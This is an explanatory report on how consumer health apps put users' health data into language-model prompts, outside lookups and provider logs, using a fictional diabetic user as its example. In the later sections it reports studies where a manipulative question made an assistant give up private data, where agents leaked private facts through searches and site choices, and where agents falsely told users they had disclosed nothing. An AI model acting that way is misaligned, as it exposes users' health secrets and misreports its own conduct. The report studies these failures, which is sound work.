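# Privacy of personal health data in the prompts that consumer health apps send to language models

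## What a health app puts into a prompt

People choose consumer health apps themselves, without a doctor or hospital, to track food, sleep, medicines, symptoms or test results. Many of these apps now answer questions with a language model, a program that generates text in reply to text. To make the answer fit the user, the app adds personal data to the question. The full text sent to the model for one request, called the per-call prompt, contains the app's instructions, the user's data and the question. The user writes only the question and rarely sees the rest.

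Most of the personal data in a prompt comes from the health profile, a stored summary of the user's age, conditions, medicines, allergies and goals. Some apps also hold a longitudinal record, which is one person's health data over time, such as dated visits, laboratory results and sensor readings. The app operator, the company that runs the app and assembles the prompt, decides how much of this data to include. The prompt then goes to the model provider, the company that runs the language model, which is sometimes also the app operator.

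The health research organisation KFF (2026) surveyed 1,343 US adults between 24 February and 2 March for its *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*. It found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Of these, 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes, which is 13% of all adults and 19% of those under 30. Among all adults, 77% were concerned about the privacy of medical information that AI tools receive, as were 65% of those who had uploaded their own.

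Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports nearly the same share of users, 34%, from a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. One adult in five had used a chatbot to help understand lab results. Among the health users, 29% would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable. Good Morning America reported another KFF poll in which 29% of Americans used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites OpenAI's own count of over 230 million people worldwide who ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week.

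These surveys cover AI tools in general, and "uploading" suggests deliberately attaching a file. An app that fills in the profile automatically discloses the same sort of data, so the 41% probably excludes some people whose data is shared this way.

### Why the data travels every time

A language model gets its general knowledge from training, and its parameters then stay fixed, so they contain nothing about a person who installed a health app last week. When the app sends a question through a model API, the interface that carries prompts to the provider and returns answers, the model works from the text in that request. The next request starts without that text. For the advice to take account of a user's diabetes, the app therefore has to mention the diabetes in every prompt. The app company or the model provider can also store a memory, a file of facts about the user that software adds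 to the prompt. This changes where the data is kept between questions, but the data still ends up in the prompt.

*Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (Sayres, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how adding health records to prompts affects the helpfulness of a model's answers. The Google team paired 2,257 health questions with 1,945 patient records, replacing the real names and dates with fake ones. Gemini 3.0 Flash answered each question without a record, with a short profile of demographics, conditions and medicines, and with full clinical notes. Clinicians rated a subset of 95 for helpfulness on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean was 0.13 without a record, 0.53 with the short profile and 0.49 with the full notes. The raters complained that answers given without a record did not account for the person's medicines, allergies or history, such as a past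 diagnosis of sleep apnoea.

The raters could see the whole record, so a generic answer looks worse to them than it would to someone who had not read it. Still, an app operator who wants useful answers has a real reason to send personal data.

### One question, step by step

Anna Keller, a fictional 47-year-old, has type 2 diabetes and depression. She takes metformin for the diabetes and sertraline for the depression, is allergic to penicillin, and keeps three dated blood-sugar results in a nutrition app. One afternoon she scans the barcode of a snack bar and types, "Can I eat this now?" The app and the bar are also fictional, but the steps in this example are based on how such systems work in practice, and developers have published descriptions of several of them.

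West Health, a US non-profit, and the polling company Gallup surveyed 5,660 adults in late 2025. Of those who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 59% had asked about nutrition or exercise and 46% about the side effects of medicines.

The app first loads Anna's stored profile from the operator's database. Engineers with access to the database can read it, and so can the company that hosts the database, unless encryption prevents it. *PIA* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at the South Korean internet company NAVER, describes the data store behind a consumer health agent already in production. The store sorts a user's data into ten types of lasting information, including sex, age, allergies, family history, disability, usual clinic and insurance, and thirteen types of dated events, including laboratory results, prescriptions, single meals, nights of sleep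 and pregnancy. Each record includes a quotation from the user as evidence. The system masks personally identifiable information before it stores anything.

Next, software selects the records that seem relevant to the question, using fixed rules, text search or another language model. If a model does the selecting, the candidate records go into a separate prompt, and whoever runs that model can read all of them. In PIA, a model also decides whether answering each message requires stored data and whether the message contains anything worth storing.

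To answer Anna's question, the app also needs facts about the bar. It sends the barcode to a lookup database, an index of foods, medicines, barcodes, clinics or web pages, and gets back ingredients and nutrition values. If another company runs the database, that company learns at least that somebody asked about this product at this time. Apps can use other outside services too. *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (2026) describes an assistant for low- and middle-income countries that uses an external scheduling service to trigger reminders. The design also allows for the use of Pinecone, a hosted database, to search documents that users upload. The system schedules some automated summaries when a user signs up, so the user's data may well enter a prompt on a day when they ask nothing.

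The operator then adds instructions on the model's role, topics to avoid and the length of the answer. These contain no personal data and are usually the same for every user. The prompt also includes personal fields, some of which may not come from the user. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), a paper by Google researchers, describes a health-agent prompt that combines formatting and safety rules with demographics and summary statistics from a wearable device. In one test condition, the researchers added predictions from SensorFM, a separate model that estimates health conditions from sensor data. The predictions included high blood lipids, sleep disturbance and the score on PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire. A prompt can therefore contain a suspected medical condition that the user never entered and may not know about.

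The prompt ends with Anna's sentence, the only part she writes. Because it is free text, it can contain anything, including the names of relatives and doctors.

The app sends the finished prompt to the model API, either directly from the phone or through the operator's server. Encryption protects the prompt from eavesdroppers in transit, but the model provider has to process the text in readable form, so its systems then hold everything in it. Yoon and colleagues avoid involving a second company by running open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on in-house machines.

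The app's operator and the model provider may both log prompts and answers. The operator's log helps engineers find faults, and both the engineers and any outside monitoring service they use can read it. The provider may keep a copy for a period set in its terms.

The model's answer returns by the same path as the prompt, and the same parties can read it. It often repeats the user's data ("with your diabetes and a reading of 131…"), so it is about as sensitive as the prompt, and the app commonly saves it in the chat history. Some systems also extract new facts from the conversation. PIA, for example, turns a user's statements into new records, which can then appear in later prompts.

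### The prompt, field by field

Suppose that Anna's operator took the simplest route and sent everything. What the prompt reveals depends on the kind of detail in each field. A direct identifier, such as a name, an email address or a record number, identifies a person by itself. A quasi-identifier, such as age, sex, a date or a rare diagnosis, can identify a person only in combination with other details. A medical fact describes a person's health. One field can contain two of these kinds of detail. For example, a dated blood test is a medical fact, and its date is a quasi-identifier for anyone with access to the laboratory's list.

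| Field | Content (invented) | Kind | Needed for the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Act as a nutrition assistant, give no diagnosis, use under 100 words | No personal data | Yes |
| Name | Anna Keller | Direct identifier | No |
| Account number | 204771 | Direct identifier | No |
| Age | 47 | Quasi-identifier | No |
| Sex | Female | Quasi-identifier | No |
| Condition | Type 2 diabetes | Medical fact | Yes |
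| Condition | Depression | Medical fact | No |
| Medicine | Metformin, 1,000 mg twice a day | Medical fact | No |
| Medicine | Sertraline, 50 mg a day | Medical fact | No |
| Allergy | Penicillin | Medical fact | No |
| Fasting blood sugar | 131 mg/dL, 24 September 2026 | Medical fact; the date is a quasi-identifier | The value helps, the date does not |
| Fasting blood sugar | 139 mg/dL, 18 June 2026 | Medical fact; the date is a quasi-identifier | No |
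| Fasting blood sugar | 148 mg/dL, 12 March 2026 | Medical fact; the date is a quasi-identifier | No |
| Scanned product | Oat and honey bar, 40 g, 24 g carbohydrate, 14 g of it sugar | No personal data by itself | Yes |
| Question | Can I eat this now? | No identifier in this wording | Yes |

Twelve of the fifteen fields describe Anna, and two of those, her diabetes and her latest reading, help with the snack bar. A dietitian might want the earlier readings too, to see how her blood sugar is changing. The app could work out the trend and send the word "falling" instead.

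The penicillin allergy ends up in the prompt because of how apps store allergies. PIA, for example, has a single allergy type for drugs, foods and the environment, and a peanut allergy would matter a great deal here. Whether Anna's medicines are relevant depends on what is in the bar. Sayres and colleagues include St John's wort, a herbal remedy, taken with antidepressants of sertraline's class among the dangerous combinations that a good answer must avoid. If the bar contained St John's wort, Anna would need a warning, but the app could compare the ingredient list with her medicines before sending anything.

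Deleting the name and account number would remove both direct identifiers. The prompt would still describe a 47-year-old woman with diabetes and depression who had blood tests on three particular days. Researchers use k-anonymity to measure how many people fit such a description. Also deleting the word "depression" would do little to hide the diagnosis if sertraline stayed on the list, since doctors prescribe it mainly for depression and anxiety.

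### Three ways of choosing what to send

Sending the whole profile is the easiest design to build, because developers don't have to work out which data matters. *PA-CoT* (Garmashov, Kulin and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the usual design for a nutrition product, in which data accumulates automatically and the app sends the current profile with each question. The profile in the study contains sex, age, height, weight, activity, goals, diet, intolerances, nutrition statistics over 7, 30 and 90 days, and sleep and stress data. The study compared twelve ways of prompting GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's API on 200 nutrition questions. A second model scored how well each answer used the profile, from 1 to 5.

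All twelve methods received the profile. A plain request scored 2.34, ordinary step-by-step prompting scored 4.45, and the team's own method, in which a first model call lists the profile values that matter, scored 4.71. So OpenAI received the same personal data with the worst method as with the best, and a user of the plain version would have got little in return. In its full form, the team's method also makes four successive model calls for one question, and repeats some of them if the profile has gaps or a safety check fails.

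The profile can be much longer than the question. In Sayres and colleagues' data, the average web-search question had 7 words and the average short profile 269. The profile attached to "Is snoring unhealthy?" described a 55-year-old man with sleep apnoea, which is relevant, but also with bipolar disorder, nicotine dependence, neck surgery and a pacemaker. The full clinical notes averaged 12,921 words, and the longest record had 77,151. Sensor data is even longer. *HiMe* (2026), on an agent for wearable devices, notes that the raw long-term signal does not fit into the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, so an app with such data has to summarise or select.

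An app that retrieves only the matching parts would find Anna's diabetes and blood-sugar results and leave her sertraline and penicillin records in the database. But a fact that would change the answer may not resemble the question. Yoon and colleagues illustrate this with a synthetic user who wants a late-night snack. With only the matching records, which show earlier bowls of ramen before bed, the answer amounts to "sure". Adding the user's shrimp and peanut allergies only rules out some alternatives. Adding two blood-fat panels, in which triglycerides rose from 135 to 232 mg/dL and HDL cholesterol fell from 55 to 31, changes the advice to skipping the snack tonight. These answers are illustrations, and the team did not measure how often history changes a decision.

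PIA therefore both retrieves matching records and adds a "context pack" to every turn. The pack contains the user's lasting profile, recent records and seven written summaries, which cover the user's situation, body, habits, medical constraints, goals, preferences and advisable next steps. Each summary is 300 to 500 characters long, so the summaries alone add 2,100 to 3,500 characters, whatever the user asks.

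If retrieval uses a model run by an outside provider to select the relevant data, that provider still receives all of the user's data. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) tested an assistant built on Gemini Ultra with all of a user's data in its standing instructions. A single manipulative question from an outside party cut the share of private data it protected from 94% to 45%. When a separate model passed on only the fields that suited the task, protection under the same attack was 97%, but that model still had access to all the data.

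The model can also request data itself through tools, which are functions in the app that it can call by name. The first prompt then needs only the instructions, the question and a list of these tools. *RubricsTree* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google research agent with eight tools and prints its trace for the question "How do I improve hypertension?" The model made seven tool calls over five rounds before it wrote an answer. It requested the user profile and laboratory values first, then a week of activity and heart data, and finally minutes of deep, light and REM sleep.

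How much such an agent discloses depends on how narrowly the developers write the tools. The sensor tool takes a list of metrics, so the model can retrieve heart rate alone. The profile and laboratory tools take no input. The profile tool returns age, occupation and existing conditions together, and the laboratory tool returns every panel on file. With tools like these, Anna's question about a snack bar could easily bring her depression into the prompt in the first round, and each later round would include it again, along with whatever the model had retrieved since.

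*HiMe* moves the agent and its database onto the user's own hardware, so the data no longer passes through the operator's server. The prompt stays on that hardware only if the language model runs there too.

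## Diet and medicine advisers that query outside databases

When a diet app looks up a user's snack bar in another company's database, what the query discloses depends a good deal on whether fixed code in the app or the language model writes it.

*ChatDiet* (Yang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2024) describes a diet adviser that uses fixed code. The data came from one volunteer, who logged meals in the food-diary app Cronometer for about three years, wore a ring that recorded sleep and heart rate, and used a smart scale. Software used these records to estimate how each nutrient affected the volunteer's sleep, activity and heart.

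If the volunteer asks for a food that increases deep sleep, the code finds the nutrients that matter for deep sleep, ranks the foods in a table by how much of those nutrients they contain per calorie, and keeps the top ten. It turns the numbers into sentences, for example that vitamin B1 has an effect on deep sleep of 14.3 per unit. Then it sends the sentences, the ten foods and the question to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, with an instruction to recommend only foods from the list.

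OpenAI therefore learns what the person asked and how some nutrients seem to affect their sleep, but doesn't receive three years of meals and heart data. No food database receives the question, because the program loads Cronometer's food table and searches it. The team mentions Nutritionix, a food database with an API, as another option. An app that used it would send Nutritionix a query whenever it needed facts about a food.

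Yang's team built ChatDiet on openCHA, an open-source framework. *Conversational health agents* (Abbasian, Azimi and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework in full. A developer connects openCHA to outside sources such as medical records, search engines and analysis programs, and a language model decides which to call. The model drafts three plans, lists the pros and cons of each and picks one. A second component carries out the plan and returns the results, and the model may then plan further steps.

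In one demonstration of openCHA, the developers connected a health database and Google Search, so the same planner could read a person's sleep data and write web queries. If a question is not in English, the framework can first send it to Google Translate, which gives Google the user's own words. Another agent built on openCHA detected emotions in users' speech. In 500 tests, it used the detected emotion to run a relevant web search 61% of the time, so a guess about the user's mood can influence what a search engine receives. Abbasian and colleagues leave compliance with privacy law to whoever deploys an agent, and advise developers to check the security of every outside source they connect.

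### What the database operator sees

The operator of an outside database receives the search term, the time, the IP address of the phone or server that sent the query, and often a key or name that identifies the app. Four free services that a diet or medicine app might use illustrate this.

Open Food Facts, a volunteer-built database of packaged foods, asks every app to send its name, version and a contact email address with each request. An app with "diabetes" in its name would therefore disclose something about its users' health even when they scan a carton of milk. The sample searches in the *FoodData Central API Guide*, which covers the US Department of Agriculture's nutrient database, put the developer's key and the search words in the web address, which web servers commonly log. The service also accepts searches in the request body, which ordinary logs usually leave out.

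The other two services cover medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration runs openFDA, which offers drug labels, side-effect reports and recalls. Its request limits are listed on openFDA's *Authentication* page. RxNav, from the US National Library of Medicine, looks up drug names and classes and also limits requests by IP address.

| Service | Request limits |
|---|---|
| Open Food Facts | 100 product reads and 10 searches a minute |
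| FoodData Central | 1,000 requests an hour per IP address |
| openFDA | 1,000 a day per IP address without a key, 120,000 a day per key with one |
| RxNav | 20 a second per IP address, 100 a second with a key |

To enforce a limit per address, an operator has to count each address's requests for at least a second, an hour or a day, depending on the limit, but this doesn't show that it keeps the queries for longer. Neither Open Food Facts' introduction to its API nor USDA's guide states how long request logs are kept, so a careful developer should assume that logs exist.

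### Five lookups from one phone

Suppose that Anna's app calls these services directly from her phone, and that she uses it five times in one week.

| Lookup | Service | What it suggests by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Barcode of the oat and honey bar | Open Food Facts | Somebody is looking at a snack bar |
| Metformin | RxNav | Type 2 diabetes |
| Sertraline | RxNav | Depression or anxiety |
| St John's wort | RxNav | Low mood |
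| Prenatal vitamin | RxNav | Pregnancy |

Open Food Facts learns very little from Anna's queries. RxNav's operator receives four queries from one address in one week, which together suggest that the sender has diabetes, takes an antidepressant, may be about to combine it with a herb that is dangerous alongside it, and is pregnant. Anna isn't pregnant and looked up the vitamin for her sister, but anyone who used the profile against her would have no way of knowing that.

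None of the queries contains Anna's name. How reliably they can be linked to one another depends on the IP address they come from. A home connection can keep the same address for weeks, but a whole household shares it, and a mobile network may put many customers behind one address. If the app sends an account or device number with each query, the link is certain. Anna's internet provider knows which customer has the address, and someone who holds a registry of named patients could try to match the details in the queries against it.

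### Inferring the user from an agent's searches

Anna's five lookups are simple and typed by hand. An agent researching a question for her may run dozens of searches, and recent experiments have measured how much an observer can infer from such searches.

In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's web queries reveal private information, using business documents rather than health records. The agents had to answer 1,001 chains of linked questions, most of which drew on both a company's private files and public web pages. A second model received only the agent's web queries, in order, and had to infer private facts about the company. The researchers counted a leak when at least one of the second model's answers or claims was fully or partly right.

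In one example, an agent searches the web twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a company called Lee's Market. It then finds the answer, 15%, in a private file and includes that figure in its next web query. Each query looks harmless on its own, but an observer who reads all three can guess the growth rate.

A small open model, Qwen3-4B, leaked in 34.0% of runs. Adding a warning about leaks to its instructions lowered this to 25.5%, mainly because the model searched the web less. Training that rewarded only progress on the task, such as searching the right source and picking the document with the answer, raised leakage to 51.8%, partly because the model learned to search more. Adding a penalty for queries that revealed private information cut leakage to 6.5%, and the model still solved 58.1% of the chains, up from 48.7% before training. A different judge, Claude Opus 4.7, found leaks more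 often, in 52.0% of the untrained model's runs and 14.3% of the privacy-trained model's runs on 100 test chains.

These figures come from three synthetic companies and an observer who sees every query for a single task, so they are weak evidence of the rate for a health agent. But the same thing could easily happen to Anna. If an agent reads her profile and then searches for "St John's wort with sertraline and metformin", it tells the search company about two of her prescriptions.

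Encryption hides those search words from her internet provider, but the provider can usually still see which sites the agent visits. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an observer could learn from the site names alone. The agents ran on the user's own machine and visited an average of about 65 to 144 different domains per question, depending on the test set and the agent. The researchers gave GPT-4o five example questions, each with the sites visited for it, then asked it to reconstruct 20 unseen questions from the sites alone. A model scored the reconstructions from 0 to 1. They averaged 0.77 for having the same purpose as the original question and 0.735 for needing the same kind of source, but only 0.52 for naming the same subject. The observer often learned roughly what the user wanted but was less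 reliable on the details.

A second test measured how many of a person's 32 traits could be inferred from the sites visited. The people were invented, and a model wrote a week of questions for each one that reflected five of the traits. For most of the 35 people tested, seven sessions revealed 12 to 14 traits with a similarity score above 0.7, and for some as many as 19. Three sessions mostly revealed 6 to 10. Health insurance status scored highest, at 0.98, and veteran status scored 0.90. Both are easy to guess, since most Americans have insurance and are not veterans, so the increase from three sessions to seven is better evidence that the sites visited reveal traits than the top scores are. The test assumed that the user had no VPN (a service that hides traffic from the internet provider) and no encryption of site names.

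The owner of a single website can also learn private facts from what an agent clicks. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had agents read a private fact on one site and then complete a task on a second site, with instructions not to tell any website the user's personal details. The second site offered one option for each possible version of the fact and a general option that worked just as well. Across 9,760 sessions with six models, agents that held a private fact chose the matching option 61.1% of the time. In sessions where agents had written in their own notes that they must not share the fact, they still revealed it 56.7% of the time. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user in its final message that it had disclosed nothing.

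The 20 kinds of fact included the user's health provider and accounts with stigmatized services. The researchers designed the second site so that it always offered a revealing option, which real sites often won't do. But a health site with separate sections for diabetes, depression and pregnancy is similar, and an agent that has Anna's profile might go straight to the depression section.

### Keeping a local copy

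An app that keeps its own copy of a database doesn't send lookups to an outside server. Open Food Facts offers its data as CSV or JSONL files, and USDA places its data in the public domain. API Evangelist, a directory of APIs, lists bulk downloads for every openFDA dataset. NLM releases RxNorm, the drug vocabulary behind RxNav, as files.

If the copy is on the phone, nobody else sees the query, but if it is on the app operator's server, the operator does. The main drawback is that the copy can be out of date. According to USDA's *About Us* page, the agency updates its branded foods monthly in the API but produces downloads only every six months. An old sugar value is probably acceptable for Anna. For someone with a peanut allergy, it is dangerous if the copy misses a recipe change from four months ago, so the app should at least show the date of its data.

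An app can also avoid the lookup by reading the ingredients from the packet. *Digital health shopping assistant with React Native* (Govoruhina and Nikiforova, 2022) describes Diet Helper, which photographs the ingredient list, converts it to text and compares it with the ingredients that the user avoids. It needs no product database, and the label is usually more up to date than a downloaded database. However, the app stores each user's diets and avoided ingredients in Firebase, Google's cloud database, with an account that includes an email address. Google therefore holds this information, but not what the user scans.

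### Sending lookups through the app's server

The app can also send each lookup through its own server, so the database operator sees the server's address instead of the user's and receives all users' queries mixed together. This hides an individual user well in an app with 100,000 users but poorly in one with 20. It doesn't protect a query whose wording identifies someone, such as a search that includes a name.

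The services' rules give developers reasons both to route queries through a server and to send them directly from the phone. USDA requires a key in every request and makes the developer responsible for keeping it private, which is easier on a server than inside an app that anyone can download and take apart. Open Food Facts counts its limits per user when phones call it directly, but all of a server's users must share 100 product reads a minute. At USDA's default limit, 1,000 people who each look up one food an hour use up the whole allowance, although developers can ask for more.

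A cache, which keeps recent answers for reuse, reduces the number of lookups an app sends to an outside database. The National Library of Medicine recommends keeping results from RxNav, its drug information service, for 12 to 24 hours to reduce the load on its servers. If one user asked about metformin this morning, another user's metformin lookup this afternoon never leaves the app's server. However, the app operator can now record every lookup next to a user's account, in a log that can leak.

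### Adding decoys

Jeong and colleagues had a model write decoy questions on related topics and ran them alongside the real question to hide it. One decoy lowered the score for recovering the real question's purpose from 0.77 to 0.61, and five lowered it to 0.565. The decoys worked less well when the team shuffled all the site visits together, with a score of 0.65 for five decoys. The test used only 20 questions, so small differences between these scores mean little.

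Decoys also did little to hide some lasting traits. The median score for work-related traits fell by 24%, but the score for behavioural traits didn't change. Every decoy takes time and bandwidth, and each one sent to a lookup database counts towards its limits. Having the agent use fewer sites gave a similar benefit. With a tenth of the domains, the purpose score was again 0.61, and a model rated the usefulness of the agent's reports at 8.54, compared with 8.55 for the full set.

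Decoys can fail to hide a drug lookup if the app repeats it with new decoys each time. Suppose Anna's app looks up metformin every month and adds four decoys, chosen at random from a list of 2,000 medicines. The chance that any decoy appears in both of two given months is about 4 × 4 / 2,000, or 0.8%, so an observer who compares those months will find that metformin is the only medicine on both lists more than 99% of the time. To prevent this, the app would have to choose Anna's decoys once and reuse them every time.

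### Private information retrieval

Private information retrieval lets someone fetch a record from a database without the operator learning which record it was. Benny Chor, Oded Goldreich, Eyal Kushilevitz and Madhu Sudan introduced it in 1995 with a method that uses two servers. Both servers hold the same database, and their operators must not share what they see.

Take a toy database of six medicines, where each record is a single number, the page of a printed leaflet.

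| Item | Medicine | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amoxicillin | 12 |
| 2 | Ibuprofen | 35 |
| 3 | Metformin | 48 |
| 4 | Omeprazole | 61 |
| 5 | Sertraline | 74 |
| 6 | Warfarin | 90 |

Suppose Anna wants item 3 of six. Her phone tosses a coin for each item and puts the item in a set if the coin shows heads. Say this gives the set {1, 4, 5}. The phone then makes a second set that differs only in item 3. Since the first set lacks item 3, the phone adds it and gets {1, 3, 4, 5}. If the first set had included item 3, the phone would have removed it.

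The phone sends the first set to server A and the second to server B, and each server adds up the records in its set. Server A returns 12 + 61 + 74 = 147. Server B returns 12 + 48 + 61 + 74 = 195. The phone subtracts the first total from the second and gets 48, the record for metformin. Real systems combine the records' bits in a way that does the same job as this arithmetic.

Server A receives only the result of six coin tosses, and each of the 64 possible sets was equally likely whichever medicine Anna wanted. The same is true of server B, because reversing one fair coin toss leaves a fair coin toss. But if the two operators compare their sets, they see that only item 3 differs. Even without comparing, each operator learns that somebody at Anna's address used a medicine database at that moment.

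The method is also inefficient. For a database of 100,000 products, each set takes 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, and each server has to add up about 50,000 records to answer one question. Later methods shorten the messages, and some need only one server, but they rely on encryption that takes more computation. In the simplest schemes, the servers have to work through the whole database for each request, because skipping a record would reveal that Anna didn't want it.

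Open Food Facts and the USDA take barcodes, food numbers and search words in plain form, so an app operator who wanted private retrieval would have to find two independent companies to host copies of the databases. For data that anyone may download, a copy on the phone gives better privacy with much less work. Private retrieval makes more sense when the database is too large for a phone, changes every hour, or belongs to someone who won't release it.

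It also protects only the lookup. Once the phone has the record for metformin, the app adds it to the per-call prompt, so the model provider receives "metformin" in plain text even if the lookup was private. In the usual design that Garmashov and colleagues describe, the prompt also includes the user's profile.

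## What the model provider receives and keeps

The model provider receives the prompt along with details that the user never sees. Every request contains the app's API key, a secret code that shows the provider which account to bill. The key identifies the app operator, not Anna, but a diabetes app's key suggests that she may have diabetes, just as the app's name does in a food lookup.

Many operators also add an identifier for each user, so that the provider can block one abusive person without cutting off the whole app. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a field for this and ask developers to send a code instead of a name. A common choice is a hash of the email address, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same address. Nobody can unscramble a good hash directly, but anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them all and look for a match. The code also links Anna's question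 about the snack bar to the one she asked last week about sleep. Using a random number for each user would prevent the matching, but the provider could still link her questions to each other.

Anthropic offers a separate feature that stores profiles of an operator's customers. According to its *API and data retention*, Anthropic keeps these profiles until the operator deletes them, even if the operator has arranged for Anthropic to store no prompts.

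As with lookups, the provider also gets the phone's IP address if the phone calls the model API directly, but not if the request goes through the operator's server.

### Storage on the default terms

Providers keep prompts mainly to detect misuse. According to OpenAI's guide to API data, its logs may contain prompts, answers and the results of automatic checks. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to prevent harm. Some features store data separately. The Responses API keeps each response for at least 30 days by default, but a developer can turn this off. The Conversations API keeps a chat until someone deletes it, so an operator that uses it for Anna's chat history stores a second copy with OpenAI.

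Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that prompts and answers are not stored by default, except with the most capable models, while its *How long do you store my organization's data?* promises automatic deletion within 30 days. Both can be true, since 30 days is a maximum, but a careful operator should plan for the full 30. If an automatic check flags a chat as a breach of Anthropic's usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the check's scores for up to seven. This could easily affect health apps, because a question about how many sertraline tablets are dangerous might look like a request for help with self-harm.

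Google stores prompts, any added context and answers for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. Authorised employees may read what its filters flag, and the company uses these logs only to enforce its policies.

| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API | Google Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default storage | Up to 30 days, longer for some features | Up to 30 days, longer for some features | 55 days |
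| Use for training or product improvement | Only if the developer opts in | Only with express permission | Possible on the free tier, not on the paid tier |
| Zero data retention | By approval | On request, with limits for the most capable models | Google Cloud's separate service lets customers ask to opt out of abuse logging |
| Contract for HIPAA data | Yes | Yes | Through Google Cloud |

The free tier of Google's API offers the weakest privacy protection of these arrangements. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, the company doesn't use paying customers' prompts to improve its products. It may use free-tier prompts this way, according to an automated summary of the May 2026 terms by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. According to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, Google disconnects the data from the developer's account, API key and project before human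 reviewers see it. This hides who built the app, but it doesn't protect a user whose prompt begins with "Anna Keller, 47". A 2025 copy of the terms requires developers to use the paid tier for apps they offer in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

The same automated summary lists medical use among the prohibited uses of Google's API. Advising someone with diabetes about a snack bar is close enough to medical use that an operator has reason to ask Google first.

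Deletion after 30 days protects a person who stops using an app much better than one who keeps using it. Suppose Anna asks three questions a day and the app sends her whole profile, including her depression, each time. A provider that stores prompts for 30 days has 90 copies of her profile at any moment, and one that stores them for 55 days has 165. New copies replace the deleted ones, so the provider has a record of her depression for as long as she uses the app.

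### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't store the prompt or the answer after processing them. OpenAI has to approve each customer for this and sets additional requirements. Anthropic's customers have to ask the sales team, which enables it separately for each organisation. Users of a health app can't check whether its operator has such an arrangement unless the operator publishes it.

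At both OpenAI and Anthropic, zero data retention excludes features that need storage, such as uploaded files. An operator with this arrangement can therefore still leave Anna's laboratory report on OpenAI's servers by sending it through the file service. Anthropic may keep flagged chats for up to two years even under zero data retention. OpenAI scans images and keeps any that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse, so that staff can review them. The classifier might mistakenly flag a parent's photo of a baby's rash.

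In 2026 the two companies took different approaches with their strongest models. Since 9 June, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers for 30 days when organisations use its "Covered Models", which include Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic argues in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt. By default its staff can't read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in controlled cases, for example after an automatic flag, and a log they can't alter records each access.

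Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it expected customers to dislike its data-log requirement and might lose business over it. OpenAI announced its alternative in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automatic checks that look for patterns across a customer's stored requests while the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the type of risk and its severity. Anthropic planned to introduce a similar scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in phases from autumn 2026.

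OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. A nutrition app can still avoid most of this by using a less capable model, because Anthropic's 30-day rule applies only to its strongest models, and a question about Anna's snack bar probably doesn't need one.

### Contracts for HIPAA data

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies to health providers, insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. These contractors have to sign a business associate agreement, which OpenAI and Anthropic both offer for their APIs. Most apps that people choose for themselves fall outside HIPAA, so their operators don't need this agreement.

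A provider can still store prompts under an agreement of this kind. OpenAI permits patient data on covered services even when it stores that data. Anthropic treats its HIPAA arrangement as an alternative to zero data retention, with encryption, access controls and audit logs instead of immediate deletion. The agreements also exclude some API features. OpenAI excludes web search with live internet access. Anthropic's API rejects most requests that use an excluded feature, which protects operators who include one by mistake.

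### The court order to keep deleted chats

All of these terms let the provider keep data for longer when the law requires it. In 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to do so. The New York Times had sued the company in December 2023 for copying its articles to train language models. The Times and several other news publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often its answers reproduced their work.

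In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused a blanket order and asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats of people who had requested deletion. By May, OpenAI had still not told her whether it would do so without an order, and the publishers had argued that it was deleting a large number of chats. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to preserve and store separately all output logs that it would otherwise delete, expressly including chats that users had asked it to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to delete.

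The order covered people with free, Plus, Pro and Team ChatGPT accounts, and operators using the API on ordinary terms. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers with zero data retention, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). OpenAI had no stored prompts from those API customers to preserve.

Suppose Anna's app had already existed in 2025 and used OpenAI's API on ordinary terms. OpenAI would have deleted a prompt from 10 April by 10 May, three days before the order. A prompt from 20 April would have been due for deletion by 20 May, so the order would have required OpenAI to keep it. Anna would probably not have known, because she was the app's customer, not OpenAI's. Deleting the question in her app would not have removed OpenAI's copy.

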